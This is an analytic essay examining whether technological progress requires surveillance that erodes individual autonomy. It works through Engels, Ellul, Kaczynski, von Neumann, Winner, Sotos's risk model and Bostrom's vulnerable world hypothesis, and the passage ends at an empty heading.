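# Whether technological progress and individual autonomy are compatible: the argument from centralisation and surveillance

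## What the claim says and where it came from

Political thinkers have long asked whether technological progress and individual autonomy can last together, and more recently the question has also come up in work on catastrophic risk. The pessimistic answer is roughly that better technology gives individuals more power to destroy, so that to survive, a civilisation must watch and restrain its members more and more closely, until they have little freedom left to run their own lives. Critics reply that education and social norms can reduce the danger, that a society can choose to accept some of it, or that many people can share the work of watching and defending.

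The argument depends on four terms that people tend to use loosely. *Individual autonomy* means a person's ability to run their own life, which includes freedom to act, privacy, and a say in the rules they live under. *Control* means anything that narrows what individuals can do, including licensing, punishment, and stopping an act before it happens. *Surveillance* is the systematic collection of information about people in order to influence or stop what they do. *Centralisation* is the gathering of power to watch, decide or enforce into few hands. Control, surveillance and centralisation can each exist without the others. A driving test is a form of control that involves hardly any surveillance, and neighbours who run their own watch scheme collect information about strangers without any central authority. So an argument that one of the three is necessary does not establish that the others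 are.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Because they accept that cost, the threat of punishment does little to deter them.

### Four premises and a missing step

With those terms, the claim comes down to four premises:

1. Technological progress spreads destructive power: over time, more people can do more damage.
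2. Some of those people would use it.
3. Only close control of the whole population stops them, because nobody can tell in advance who they are.
4. Close control of that kind ends individual autonomy.

The usual conclusion is that progress and autonomy cannot last together. The premises support only the slightly weaker claim that a society cannot have progress, autonomy and safety from its own members all at once. The loss of autonomy follows only if the society also insists on safety and will not give up progress. Both assumptions are open to dispute. People might accept the danger, at least if it is small enough, and Ted Kaczynski, whose *Progress versus Liberty* (1971) is the bluntest statement of the claim, wanted to give up progress.

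Premise 4 is also weaker than it looks, because autonomy has several parts and close control need not destroy all of them. For example, a population that votes for cameras on every street loses privacy but keeps a say in the rules.

### What "cannot" means

People mean different things by the claim. On the strongest reading, progress and autonomy contradict each other, so no possible society could have both. One coherent description of a society with both is enough to refute this, and it is easy to give one, such as a society where every new weapon arrives with a cheap defence against it. Kaczynski gives up this reading in his first paragraph. He grants that one might imagine conditions in which freedom coexists with unfettered technology, and says only that these conditions do not exist and that nobody knows how to bring them about.

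That leaves him with a claim about practice, that progress has a very strong tendency to erode liberty. A claim of this kind needs historical support, and a few counterexamples will not refute it. This makes it easier to defend but harder to test, since a defender can always say that the tendency has not yet taken effect in a free and technically advanced society.

The claim also has a conditional version, in which progress and autonomy are incompatible only if certain technologies prove possible. One example is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Bostrom treats its truth as an open question, and he describes the cumulative effect of inventions so far as overwhelmingly positive. Someone who holds the conditional version can therefore believe that technology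 has made people freer until now.

### Machines that need discipline

Writers have reached the claim through two arguments. One is that large technical systems only run if the people in them conform. The other is that more powerful devices can do more harm, so they need more rules.

The classic statement of the argument from centralisation is Friedrich Engels's *On Authority*, a short polemic written in 1872 against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. Engels asks the reader to suppose that the revolution has already happened and the workers own the mills. Cotton still has to pass through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, before it becomes thread. The steam engine sets the rhythm, and once the workers have agreed on their hours, everyone has to keep them. Engels proposes an inscription for the factory gate, adapted from Dante: "Leave, ye that enter in,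 all autonomy behind!" He adds that railways need the same punctuality, and that on a ship in danger every life depends on instant obedience to one person.

The problem is that Engels defines "authority" very broadly, as the imposition of another's will on ours. He counts even a majority vote among workers as authority, because the outvoted individual still has to give way. Under that definition, the cotton mill example shows that machinery needs coordination, but not that it needs a boss, and it has nothing to do with surveillance. Workers who vote on their own hours lose some freedom to act but keep their say in the rules. Only the ship example comes close to requiring command by one person. Engels also reaches a fairly moderate conclusion, that authority and autonomy are relative things whose spheres change as society develops, though he expected large-scale industry to keep enlarging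 the sphere of authority.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (1954, English translation 1964), took the organisational route much further. He wrote about "technique", his term for every method, in any field, that people have rationally worked out for the sake of efficiency. Technique includes machines, office procedures and propaganda. He argued that it creates problems that only more technique can solve. One of his examples is the kitchen garbage-disposal unit, which makes housework easier but pollutes the rivers, so engineers then have to find a way to put oxygen back into the water. He thought that as these chains of problems and solutions grow longer, the individual plays a smaller part in them.

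In *Technique and the State*, Frank Elwell (2026) sets out what Ellul thought this meant for politics. The state takes on roads, schools and power grids because they outgrow private means, and governments of every ideology come to resemble one another. They also drift towards a totalitarian order, but without much terror, since torture is wasteful and unreliable. Democracies drift more slowly because they have to debate and justify each step. Elwell's example is the Patriot Act, which the United States passed within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of its provisions, Elwell says, remain in force.

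Ellul made the link to surveillance himself when he wrote about policing. In a passage quoted in Truth and Power's *Jacques Ellul on politics in the age of advanced technology*, he wrote that being sure of catching criminals requires supervising everyone, and that no party or government has to intend anything perverse for this to happen.

It is hard to know what would count as evidence against all this. Ellul admits that artisans, shopkeepers and small farmers still exist, but dismisses them as residues with no future. His more definite claims have a mixed record. Elwell points out that Ellul thought it unthinkable for mass communication to be in private hands without state ownership or strong oversight, yet private media empires appeared. Ellul also didn't act as if he thought the outcome was fixed. In *Confronting the Technological Society*, published in The New Atlantis, Samuel Matlack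 recounts Ellul's work in the French resistance and his later campaign to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism, and finds a message of freedom and hope beneath his pessimism. Ellul's work fairly supports, at most, the claim that there is a strong tendency.

### Devices that need rules

On the danger route, the whole problem is misuse, which hardly interested Ellul. He conceded that a driver can run down the neighbours, but he considered that a crime rather than a use of the car.

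The mathematician John von Neumann supplied much of the groundwork in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He wrote it for a *Fortune* series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980". Jordan Ellenberg's *The Prophet of the Atomic Age* (2025) recalls that the series was mostly cheerful, but von Neumann's piece was not. He argued that since the eighteenth century, industrial societies had absorbed the tensions of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. Now, he wrote, the effects of technology were becoming global, and there was no more room to expand.

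The essay's second half, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), explains why he saw no way to keep the useful techniques and drop the dangerous ones. They are the same techniques, or close relatives, and the more useful they are, the more they can destabilise. Even military secrecy separates the two for only perhaps half a decade. A ban on a particular technology would reward whoever broke it, so it would have to hold worldwide. An authority able to enforce such a ban would need such complete power that it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He expected that new political forms would be necessary but declined to describe them, because he thought most first guesses about the political effects of technology turn out wrong.

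Von Neumann was worried about states and their wars. He hardly considered lone individuals and drew no conclusion about personal freedom. He adds a reason why premise 1 is hard to avoid by choosing among inventions. But the same reasoning raises a problem for premise 3. If nobody can assemble the authority that a worldwide ban requires, close control may be unavailable as a remedy as well as unwelcome.

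Kaczynski argues that rules and regulations keep multiplying partly because modern devices are more powerful, and so potentially more destructive, than the ones they replace, as cars are compared with horses. He adds that a more complex system needs finer coordination of its parts, which is also Engels's point, and that corporations and governments control many important devices because they are too big or too expensive for an ordinary person to own. Since he thinks leaving technology unregulated would bring disaster, liberty can be lost without anyone meaning harm. He expected the loss to come from responsible people who sincerely believe in freedom and are good at their jobs, like the police official who wins colleagues' approval by introducing a new surveillance device.

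Kaczynski later became the Unabomber, a terrorist who murdered three people in a campaign of 16 bombings. In 1995 *The Washington Post* printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which he had signed "FC". According to the paper's note above the text, he had threatened to send another bomb "with intent to kill" unless a newspaper published it. His crimes don't settle whether his 1971 reasoning is sound, but they do make him an example of premise 2, because he was willing to kill strangers for a cause and the modest power of his home-made bombs somewhat limited what he could do.

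In the 1971 essay, Kaczynski also argued that the usual safeguards fail. People come to regard whatever amount of control they are used to as right, and they accept a little more if it removes something that shocks them. A libertarian philosophy cannot stop this, because what matters is how people behave at work, whatever they profess. A bill of rights would be too weak to protect anyone, too strict for the society to function, or so full of exceptions that legislators would keep amending it. Kaczynski concluded that the only remedy was to cut off the money for scientific research, first from the federal government, then from universities and large corporations, and eventually across the world. He admitted that this was unlikely. Von Neumann's objection also applies, since a worldwide halt to research needs a worldwide enforcer, which would have to watch a great many people.

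There is a larger gap between Kaczynski and the claim as people now make it. Most of his essay concerns society's growing power over the individual, through propaganda, conditioning, brain electrodes and genetic engineering, and he says outright that technology's principal effect is to increase society's collective power. The four premises start instead with individuals who become too powerful for society to ignore. Kaczynski did not foresee this. He predicted that advanced computers would belong wholly to an elite and that the average person would have no access to them. But as Elwell notes in *The Technological System*, another chapter of the same book, computers reached almost every home in advanced societies, and many people now carry devices with internet access.

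### Required, or merely compatible?

The political theorist Langdon Winner draws a useful distinction between these arguments in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Some people say that a technology *requires* a certain political order, much as a car requires wheels. This means practical rather than logical necessity, as it does for Kaczynski. Others say only that a technology is strongly *compatible* with a certain political order. Advocates of solar power, for instance, have argued that it suits local, democratic management, without claiming that a dictatorship could not use it.

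Winner also asks whether the order a technology requires is internal, confined to the people who operate the system, or external, extending into the society around it. Engels's mill is an internal case, since the workers go home at night. So is the atom bomb, which Winner calls inherently political because it demands a rigid chain of command under any regime. But a democracy can own such a weapon if it keeps the habits of that chain of command from spreading to the rest of its politics. The external cases are the ones that matter for the claim about autonomy.

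Winner's example is plutonium. Reactors produce it as a by-product, and in the 1970s the nuclear industry was considering recycling it as fuel. The more plutonium in circulation, the greater the chance that terrorists or criminals steal some. To prevent that, the authorities might run background checks on workers and ordinary citizens, tap telephones, recruit informers, and in an emergency impose martial law. Winner draws on a 1975 study by the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who expected growing pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. Ayres thought that once plutonium had been stolen, the argument for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover it would be almost impossible to resist.

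The plutonium argument spells out each step of the danger route, and it is more persuasive than the comparison of cars with horses. It is still a forecast about pressures, and it depends on a prior decision to use plutonium widely. Winner stresses that the first choice, whether to adopt a technology at all, is often the decisive one, and a society can decline to recycle plutonium. The general claim needs a worse case, in which no society can decline a destructive technology on behalf of all its members because individuals can adopt it themselves.

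Winner is also wary of the word "required". He observes that in societies built on large technical systems, appeals to liberty or justice tend to lose to the retort that this is no way to run a railroad. Some supposed necessities are judgements about which inconveniences people will accept.

### The other side of the ledger

Technology has also enlarged autonomy. Contraception gave people a choice about whether and when to have children. Cheap travel lets them leave a place or a ruler they dislike. Printing strengthened both rulers and their opponents. Elwell, drawing on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, reports that every major European city had at least one print shop by 1500, and that these shops printed official documents and propaganda for church and state as well as seditious material for radicals.

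So the claim has to be about the net effect on freedom, which counting rules does not measure. In Kaczynski's own example, a driver needs a licence and must obey speed limits that did not apply to a rider, but can reach places in a day that the rider could not reach in a week. Most people would call that a gain in freedom. Kaczynski's answer is that conveniences start out optional, but society then reorganises around them until nobody can do without them. In a city built for cars, a person who refuses to drive is worse off than before anyone had a car. That is a real loss, but he gives no reason to think it usually outweighs the gain.

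Gains and losses in autonomy also have no common unit. A person may have gained freedom to act over the past fifty years and lost privacy, and whether the gain outweighs the loss depends partly on what that person values. Even so, a long record of net gains would be strong evidence against a general tendency for progress to destroy autonomy, but much weaker evidence against the conditional version of the claim, which concerns devices that nobody has built yet.

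## How risk grows as more people gain destructive means

The first two premises, that destructive power spreads and that somebody would use it, combine into a simple calculation. It grew out of attempts to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations if ours is nothing special. Joshua Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) suggested that a species that can build rockets also has the computers to analyse its own genetics, and that before long some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. John Sotos turned that kind of explanation into a formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), published in an astrobiology journal.

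### Two numbers

In Sotos's model, E is the number of actors able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. A particular actor does nothing fatal this year with probability 1 − P. For civilisation to last y years, that has to go right for all E actors in every one of those years, so the chance of survival is

(1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7/(EP) years for small P. The accumulated risk reaches 1% after about 0.01/(EP) years, or one-seventieth of the median.

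Suppose that 10,000 people are able to cause ruin (E) and that each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in any given year (P). The median time to ruin is then about 700 years, but the chance of ruin reaches 1% in about ten. If the technology spreads until a million people have the same power, and no one becomes more malicious, the median drops to seven years and the chance of ruin reaches 1% in about five weeks.

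To return the 1% point to 100 years, this society has to cut its yearly risk by a factor of a thousand. It could make people a thousand times less likely to attack, or raise its *interception rate*, the share of attempted attacks it stops before they do harm, to 99.9%.

| Able actors (E), each with P = 1 in 10 million | Interception rate | 1% chance of ruin after | 50% chance of ruin after |
|---|---|---|---|
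| 10,000 | none | 10 years | 700 years |
| 180,000 | none | 7 months | 39 years |
| 1 million | none | 5 weeks | 7 years |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 100 years | 7,000 years |

A society would find it hard to know whether it had reached 99.9%. A million people with this P make about one attempt per decade, so a police force that catches only nine attackers in ten would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of catching every attacker over a century.

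The second row of the table uses Sotos's own estimate of E. He searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and counted about 180,000 people who had written five or more papers on genetics. Even with optimistic assumptions about psychology and society, he got a median survival time of decades to centuries. He also calculated that after 80 times the median, which amounts to 80 successive halvings, only one civilisation in 10^24 would be left. That would be enough to explain why we have detected no other civilisations.

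### Where the model is too gloomy, and where too hopeful

The count of geneticists could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many people are able to end civilisation. Writing five papers on genetics does not give someone that ability, and perhaps nobody alive has it. But the count leaves out students, technicians and anyone who might reach the same level with better tools.

Giving everyone the same P does less damage than one might expect. If people differ but act independently, only the average matters, because very small probabilities more or less add up. A population with a few fanatics and many saints faces the same risk as one where everybody is very slightly dangerous. (The two would be very different to police.)

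In an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks*, a blog series that criticises high estimates of such risks, the philosopher Toby Ord says that the spread of biotechnology makes the pool of people that might include someone who wants to kill everyone "thousands or millions of times larger". But the risk grows in proportion to the pool only if the newcomers are, on average, as willing and as competent as those already in it.

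Righetti (2025) makes the best attempt to estimate these things separately, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the policy institute GovAI. The study covers a much smaller disaster, an epidemic started by a lone attacker that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could engineer a known virus and get past the practical obstacles, and puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. In a scenario where AI systems coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, the pool grows to about 981,000 and the yearly chance to about 1%. The risk grows less than the number of able people, sevenfold rather than elevenfold, mainly because Righetti assumes that the newcomers, mostly people without a doctorate in laboratory biology, are several times less likely to try than those who have one.

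These numbers are largely judgement calls. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower central estimates, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. Still, dividing Righetti's baseline risk by the number of able people gives roughly one in 60 million per person per year. That is a sixth of the P in the worked example, and it is for an epidemic with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths, far short of the end of civilisation.

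Sotos also assumes that an attack succeeds once somebody triggers it, and that success is final. Both assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Many attackers give up. Of those who put in a month of work on a biological weapon, Righetti expects about a third to still be working on it after three months and 8% after a year. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times with agents such as anthrax before it settled for the nerve gas sarin. Civilisation might also recover. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over a thousand years and allowed for recovery after a collapse. Their civilisations were technologically active for between 38% and 100% of their lifespans. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but they show how much a model's result depends on whether it treats the first collapse as final.

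Many attacks can together destroy a civilisation that could survive any one of them. Bostrom points out that a technology can threaten civilisation if it makes moderate harm extremely easy, or extreme harm even moderately easy. If anyone could build a bomb that destroys a city, it would take hundreds of bombers to bring civilisation down. Bostrom thinks there would probably be that many, because in a large enough population some people will do almost anything out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

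Lone individuals may not be the right people to count. *Who Should We Fear More* describes a model in which an attack takes several steps and a few actors are much stronger than the many weak ones. In that model the likeliest culprit is a strong actor, but as the number of steps falls, the weak actors quickly become the likelier source of an attack. This supports Sotos's worry about a future in which destruction is easy, but suggests that governments and large organisations are the bigger danger until then. In a passage quoted in almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank, similarly say that the focus on a lone terrorist with a virus leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Surveillance of the general public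 would do little to reduce the danger from a government weapons laboratory.

The formula assumes that attackers act independently, and it can be wrong in either direction if they don't. If they tend to act in the same years, say during a war, the attacks fall in fewer years, and the chance of getting through a century without any is higher than the formula implies. But if each attack inspires imitators, P itself goes up, and the formula overstates that chance.

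The biggest simplification is arguably that E and P never change, which is easy to miss because it is built into the exponent.

 

If E doubles every ten years from a start of 10,000, the median falls from about 700 years to 56. If the yearly risk instead starts at 0.1% and halves every fifty years, the total risk over all future time is only about 7%. Any constant yearly risk, however small, is eventually fatal, but civilisation may never meet this particular end if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough.

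Sotos's model leaves out learning, although a single failed attack with a terrible weapon would surely change laws, budgets and habits. A society that learned from near misses would face less risk than the model predicts. Some of those changes would be new controls, however, so they might save lives but reduce autonomy.

The figure of one survivor in 10^24 is particularly fragile because it depends on every civilisation facing much the same odds. If just one in a hundred had a yearly risk a thousand times lower than the rest, nearly all of that group would survive 80 medians. Almost 1% of all civilisations would then remain, and we would need another explanation for why the sky looks empty.

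### People who mean well

The danger discussed so far comes from people who want to do harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar problem in groups where everyone wants the best for everyone. Suppose that several people can each take a step that affects them all, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each will take it if they think it is beneficial on balance. Because their estimates contain random errors, a harmful step will be taken if even one person mistakenly judges it beneficial.

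If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly judging the step to be beneficial, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which has the same form as Sotos's formula. In their main example, the harm is as large as the typical error, so p is about 16%. The chance that someone takes the step is then about 50% with four people and 58% with five. It would be 97% with twenty, the number of countries in their imagined case of nations deciding separately whether to cool the planet.

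In one real case, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting and as a reminder of home. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The curse also affects how E grows, because a secret lasts only while everyone who holds it agrees to keep it. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

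Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for instance by taking a vote and abiding by it. In the five-person example, a majority vote cuts the chance of a mistake from 58% to about 3%. Each person gives up some freedom to act but keeps a say in the decision, and no surveillance is needed. However, voting restrains only people who would respect the result.

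Deferring to the majority also has a drawback, which Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good, and that modern science may no longer need that bias because it already rewards originality.

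### Four levers

Sotos's P lumps together several things that a society can influence separately. Splitting it up gives

yearly risk ≈ able people × chance that each one tries × share of attempts that nobody intercepts × share of the remaining attacks that defences fail to contain

Four changes would lower the risk: fewer people able to cause destruction, fewer people willing to, more interception of attempts, and better defence. They affect autonomy very differently. A vaccine stockpile places little burden on anyone, whereas a licence for laboratory equipment restricts what people may do, and interception relies most heavily on surveillance.

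Because the factors multiply, smaller reductions in several of them can match a very large reduction in one. The million-person society above needed a thousandfold reduction, which it could achieve through 99.9% interception alone. It could also achieve this by cutting the number of people able to attack tenfold, halving the number of attempts per person, intercepting 90% of those attempts and containing 80% of the attacks that remain. Each of these would be hard, but none requires nearly perfect policing.

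The multiplication is accurate only if the barriers are independent. Righetti notes that someone capable enough to succeed at the laboratory work is probably also better than average at getting past the other obstacles. Attackers who get past one barrier are therefore more likely than others to get past the next, and four moderate measures may together achieve less than the multiplication implies.

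## Bostrom's argument that only surveillance is a general remedy

Several moderate measures can together replace near-perfect policing only if each has some effect on the threat. Licensing laboratory equipment does nothing to stop people from making a weapon out of household materials, and a vaccine stockpile gives no protection against a bomb. Bostrom's case for surveillance is about technologies against which most of the usual measures fail.

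### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

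Bostrom's main example, which he calls "easy nukes", is an altered version of history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the knowledge further. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would try to guess the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs, and broken glass would be easy to find.

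Bostrom expects that the destruction of a few cities would lead to paid informers, police raids on homes, constant digital monitoring and perhaps on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions would fight nuclear civil wars until nobody was left who could assemble a bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this example. It predicts devastation only if civilisation stays in what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

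- States cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He set the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thinks losses on this scale would be enough.

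### Which vulnerabilities call for watching individuals

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, according to who causes the devastation and why.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk | More caution, if everyone exercises it |
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups who want to destroy | Preventive policing in every country |
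| 2a | Nuclear weapons that favour whoever strikes first | Powerful states | Global governance |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than ours | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight damage for ordinary gain | Global governance, with penalties after the fact |

Only Type-1 vulnerabilities bear directly on the surveillance of individuals. In Type-2b, dangerous emissions take years to build up, so a state can fine polluters afterwards and let a few escape. Bostrom does imagine one Type-2b case that might need much closer social control, in which a growing mob kills anyone who refuses to join it. For Type-2a, he thinks domestic surveillance could easily make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

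Surveillance also does little to prevent honest mistakes. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons. They wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Someone who is convinced that the world is vulnerable, but expects an arms race or an accident, could therefore still see no case for watching the public.

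Not every dangerous weapon creates a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world, so it might not count as vulnerable. If a year's work instead allowed the same team to release a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

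### Ruling out the alternatives

One alternative to surveillance is to stop technological progress altogether. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic because it would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He finds it more sensible to give up selected lines of research. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth an easier route to a bomb. He would also like protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they protect against, a policy he calls *differential technological development*. But if destruction remains easier than protection however far technology advances, this policy only delays the danger.

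Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives, and thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Secrecy only delays the danger, because somebody else will make the same discovery. Controls on materials work well for plutonium but not for a common material like glass. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual, even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. More caution among well-meaning scientists does almost nothing to stop somebody who wants the disaster to happen.

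The remaining option is preventive policing, which would require states to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If 8,000 people each set out to destroy a city, the police would have to stop 7,999 of them to limit the losses to one city.

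Policing in most countries would not be enough if a single release of a pathogen anywhere could kill billions. A state that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to deal with states that refuse.

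The argument depends heavily on the word "general". Bostrom sets aside each of the other remedies because it would work against only some Type-1 technologies, but the same is true of surveillance. He says its success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, whether the preparations are visible, and whether they look different from innocent behaviour, and he expects it to handle "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 cases. If an attack took ten seconds and looked like switching on a lamp, no officer would arrive in time. Surveillance may well be the broadest remedy on his list, but it differs from the others only in degree.

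Bostrom also judges most of the remedies by whether each would be sufficient alone. This is reasonable for easy nukes, because hardly any of the remedies would do much against them. But several partial remedies together might be enough against a pathogen that takes skill and special equipment to make. Bostrom suggests that it might be prudent to begin with partial measures: tracking key materials, background checks in certain laboratories, stricter checks on the customers of biotech suppliers, and better monitoring of outbreaks. He warns that these would cover only some scenarios and that their protection might be temporary.

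### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

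Bostrom deliberately made the names sound Orwellian, as a reminder of how people might use such a system. His protections include software that blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and people monitor the officers. In another version, the software sends an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. In a milder version, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags.

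The price he gives is a condition rather than an estimate. If the cost falls to around $140 per person per year, he says, watching the entire world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, $140 each comes to about $1.1 trillion. World GDP is now somewhat above $110 trillion at market exchange rates, so the bill would be about 1%. (In 2019 it was nearer $88 trillion, and the bill would have been about 1.2%. His figure was right for that year only with an adjustment for the lower prices in poorer countries.)

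The arithmetic is therefore roughly right, but Bostrom doesn't derive the $140, which has to cover the tags, the network, the computing and the staff. Whether the panopticon is affordable depends largely on how often its software alerts an officer, because the staff alone could exceed the budget. Suppose an officer works 1,800 hours a year and costs $20,000, and each alert takes five minutes. One alert per wearer per month would require about 4.4 million officers, at a cost of $11 per wearer. One alert per wearer per day would require about 135 million officers, at a total cost of $2.7 trillion, more than twice the whole budget.

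The $140 cost would also be a heavier burden in the poorest countries, where annual output per person is a few hundred dollars, so richer states would presumably have to pay.

Surveillance costs seem to be falling, as Bostrom expected. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI supports authoritarian rule, AI has dramatically reduced the money and labour needed for large-scale surveillance. Bostrom thinks the panopticon might even save money overall, because if it worked as intended it would nearly eliminate many crimes, and states could spend less on police, courts and prisons. But cheaper surveillance helps governments find dissidents just as much as it helps them find bombers.

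### Building it before anyone needs it

A natural objection is that people can keep their privacy until a black ball appears, since they will presumably accept surveillance then. Bostrom agrees that they would probably accept it after a few clear warnings. He expects that once several cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

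Bostrom worries that there would be too little time to respond to a dangerous discovery. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale. That could leave only days or hours to react, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. International agreement is also slow. Despite the obvious danger of nuclear war, the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament over several decades.

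He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" and grants that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when somebody worse took over.

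Bostrom replies that safeguards such as structured transparency might make the system hard to misuse. He also argues that a careful project in calm times could *lower* the risk of totalitarianism, because otherwise a frightened government may build something cruder during a crisis. This second reply is partly persuasive, since governments do pass sweeping measures after attacks. But it assumes that a government that already had the careful system would not extend it when a crisis came.

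Keeping such a system on standby also poses a practical problem. If the warning time is a matter of hours, everyone must already own a tag, and the software must already be trained to recognise ordinary life in billions of homes and workplaces, which is possible only by watching the people in them. A panopticon would probably fail on its first day if it had never been run before, but testing it properly would already take away much of people's privacy.

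### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls all this a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. He says almost nothing about the downsides because he thinks people already know them well, and he does not judge whether the reasons in favour outweigh those against. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

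Bostrom's argument also supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. It does not support policing drugs, dress or opinions, unless doing so somehow helps to build that power. But the cameras installed to suppress the first kind of act could also be used to police the second.

Bostrom says the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The relevant probability for surveillance of individuals is lower, because it covers only worlds with a Type-1 vulnerability that policing could stop. A critic can attack the argument by arguing that this probability is low, by finding another remedy, or by showing that the surveillance is dangerous.

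### How likely is a black ball?

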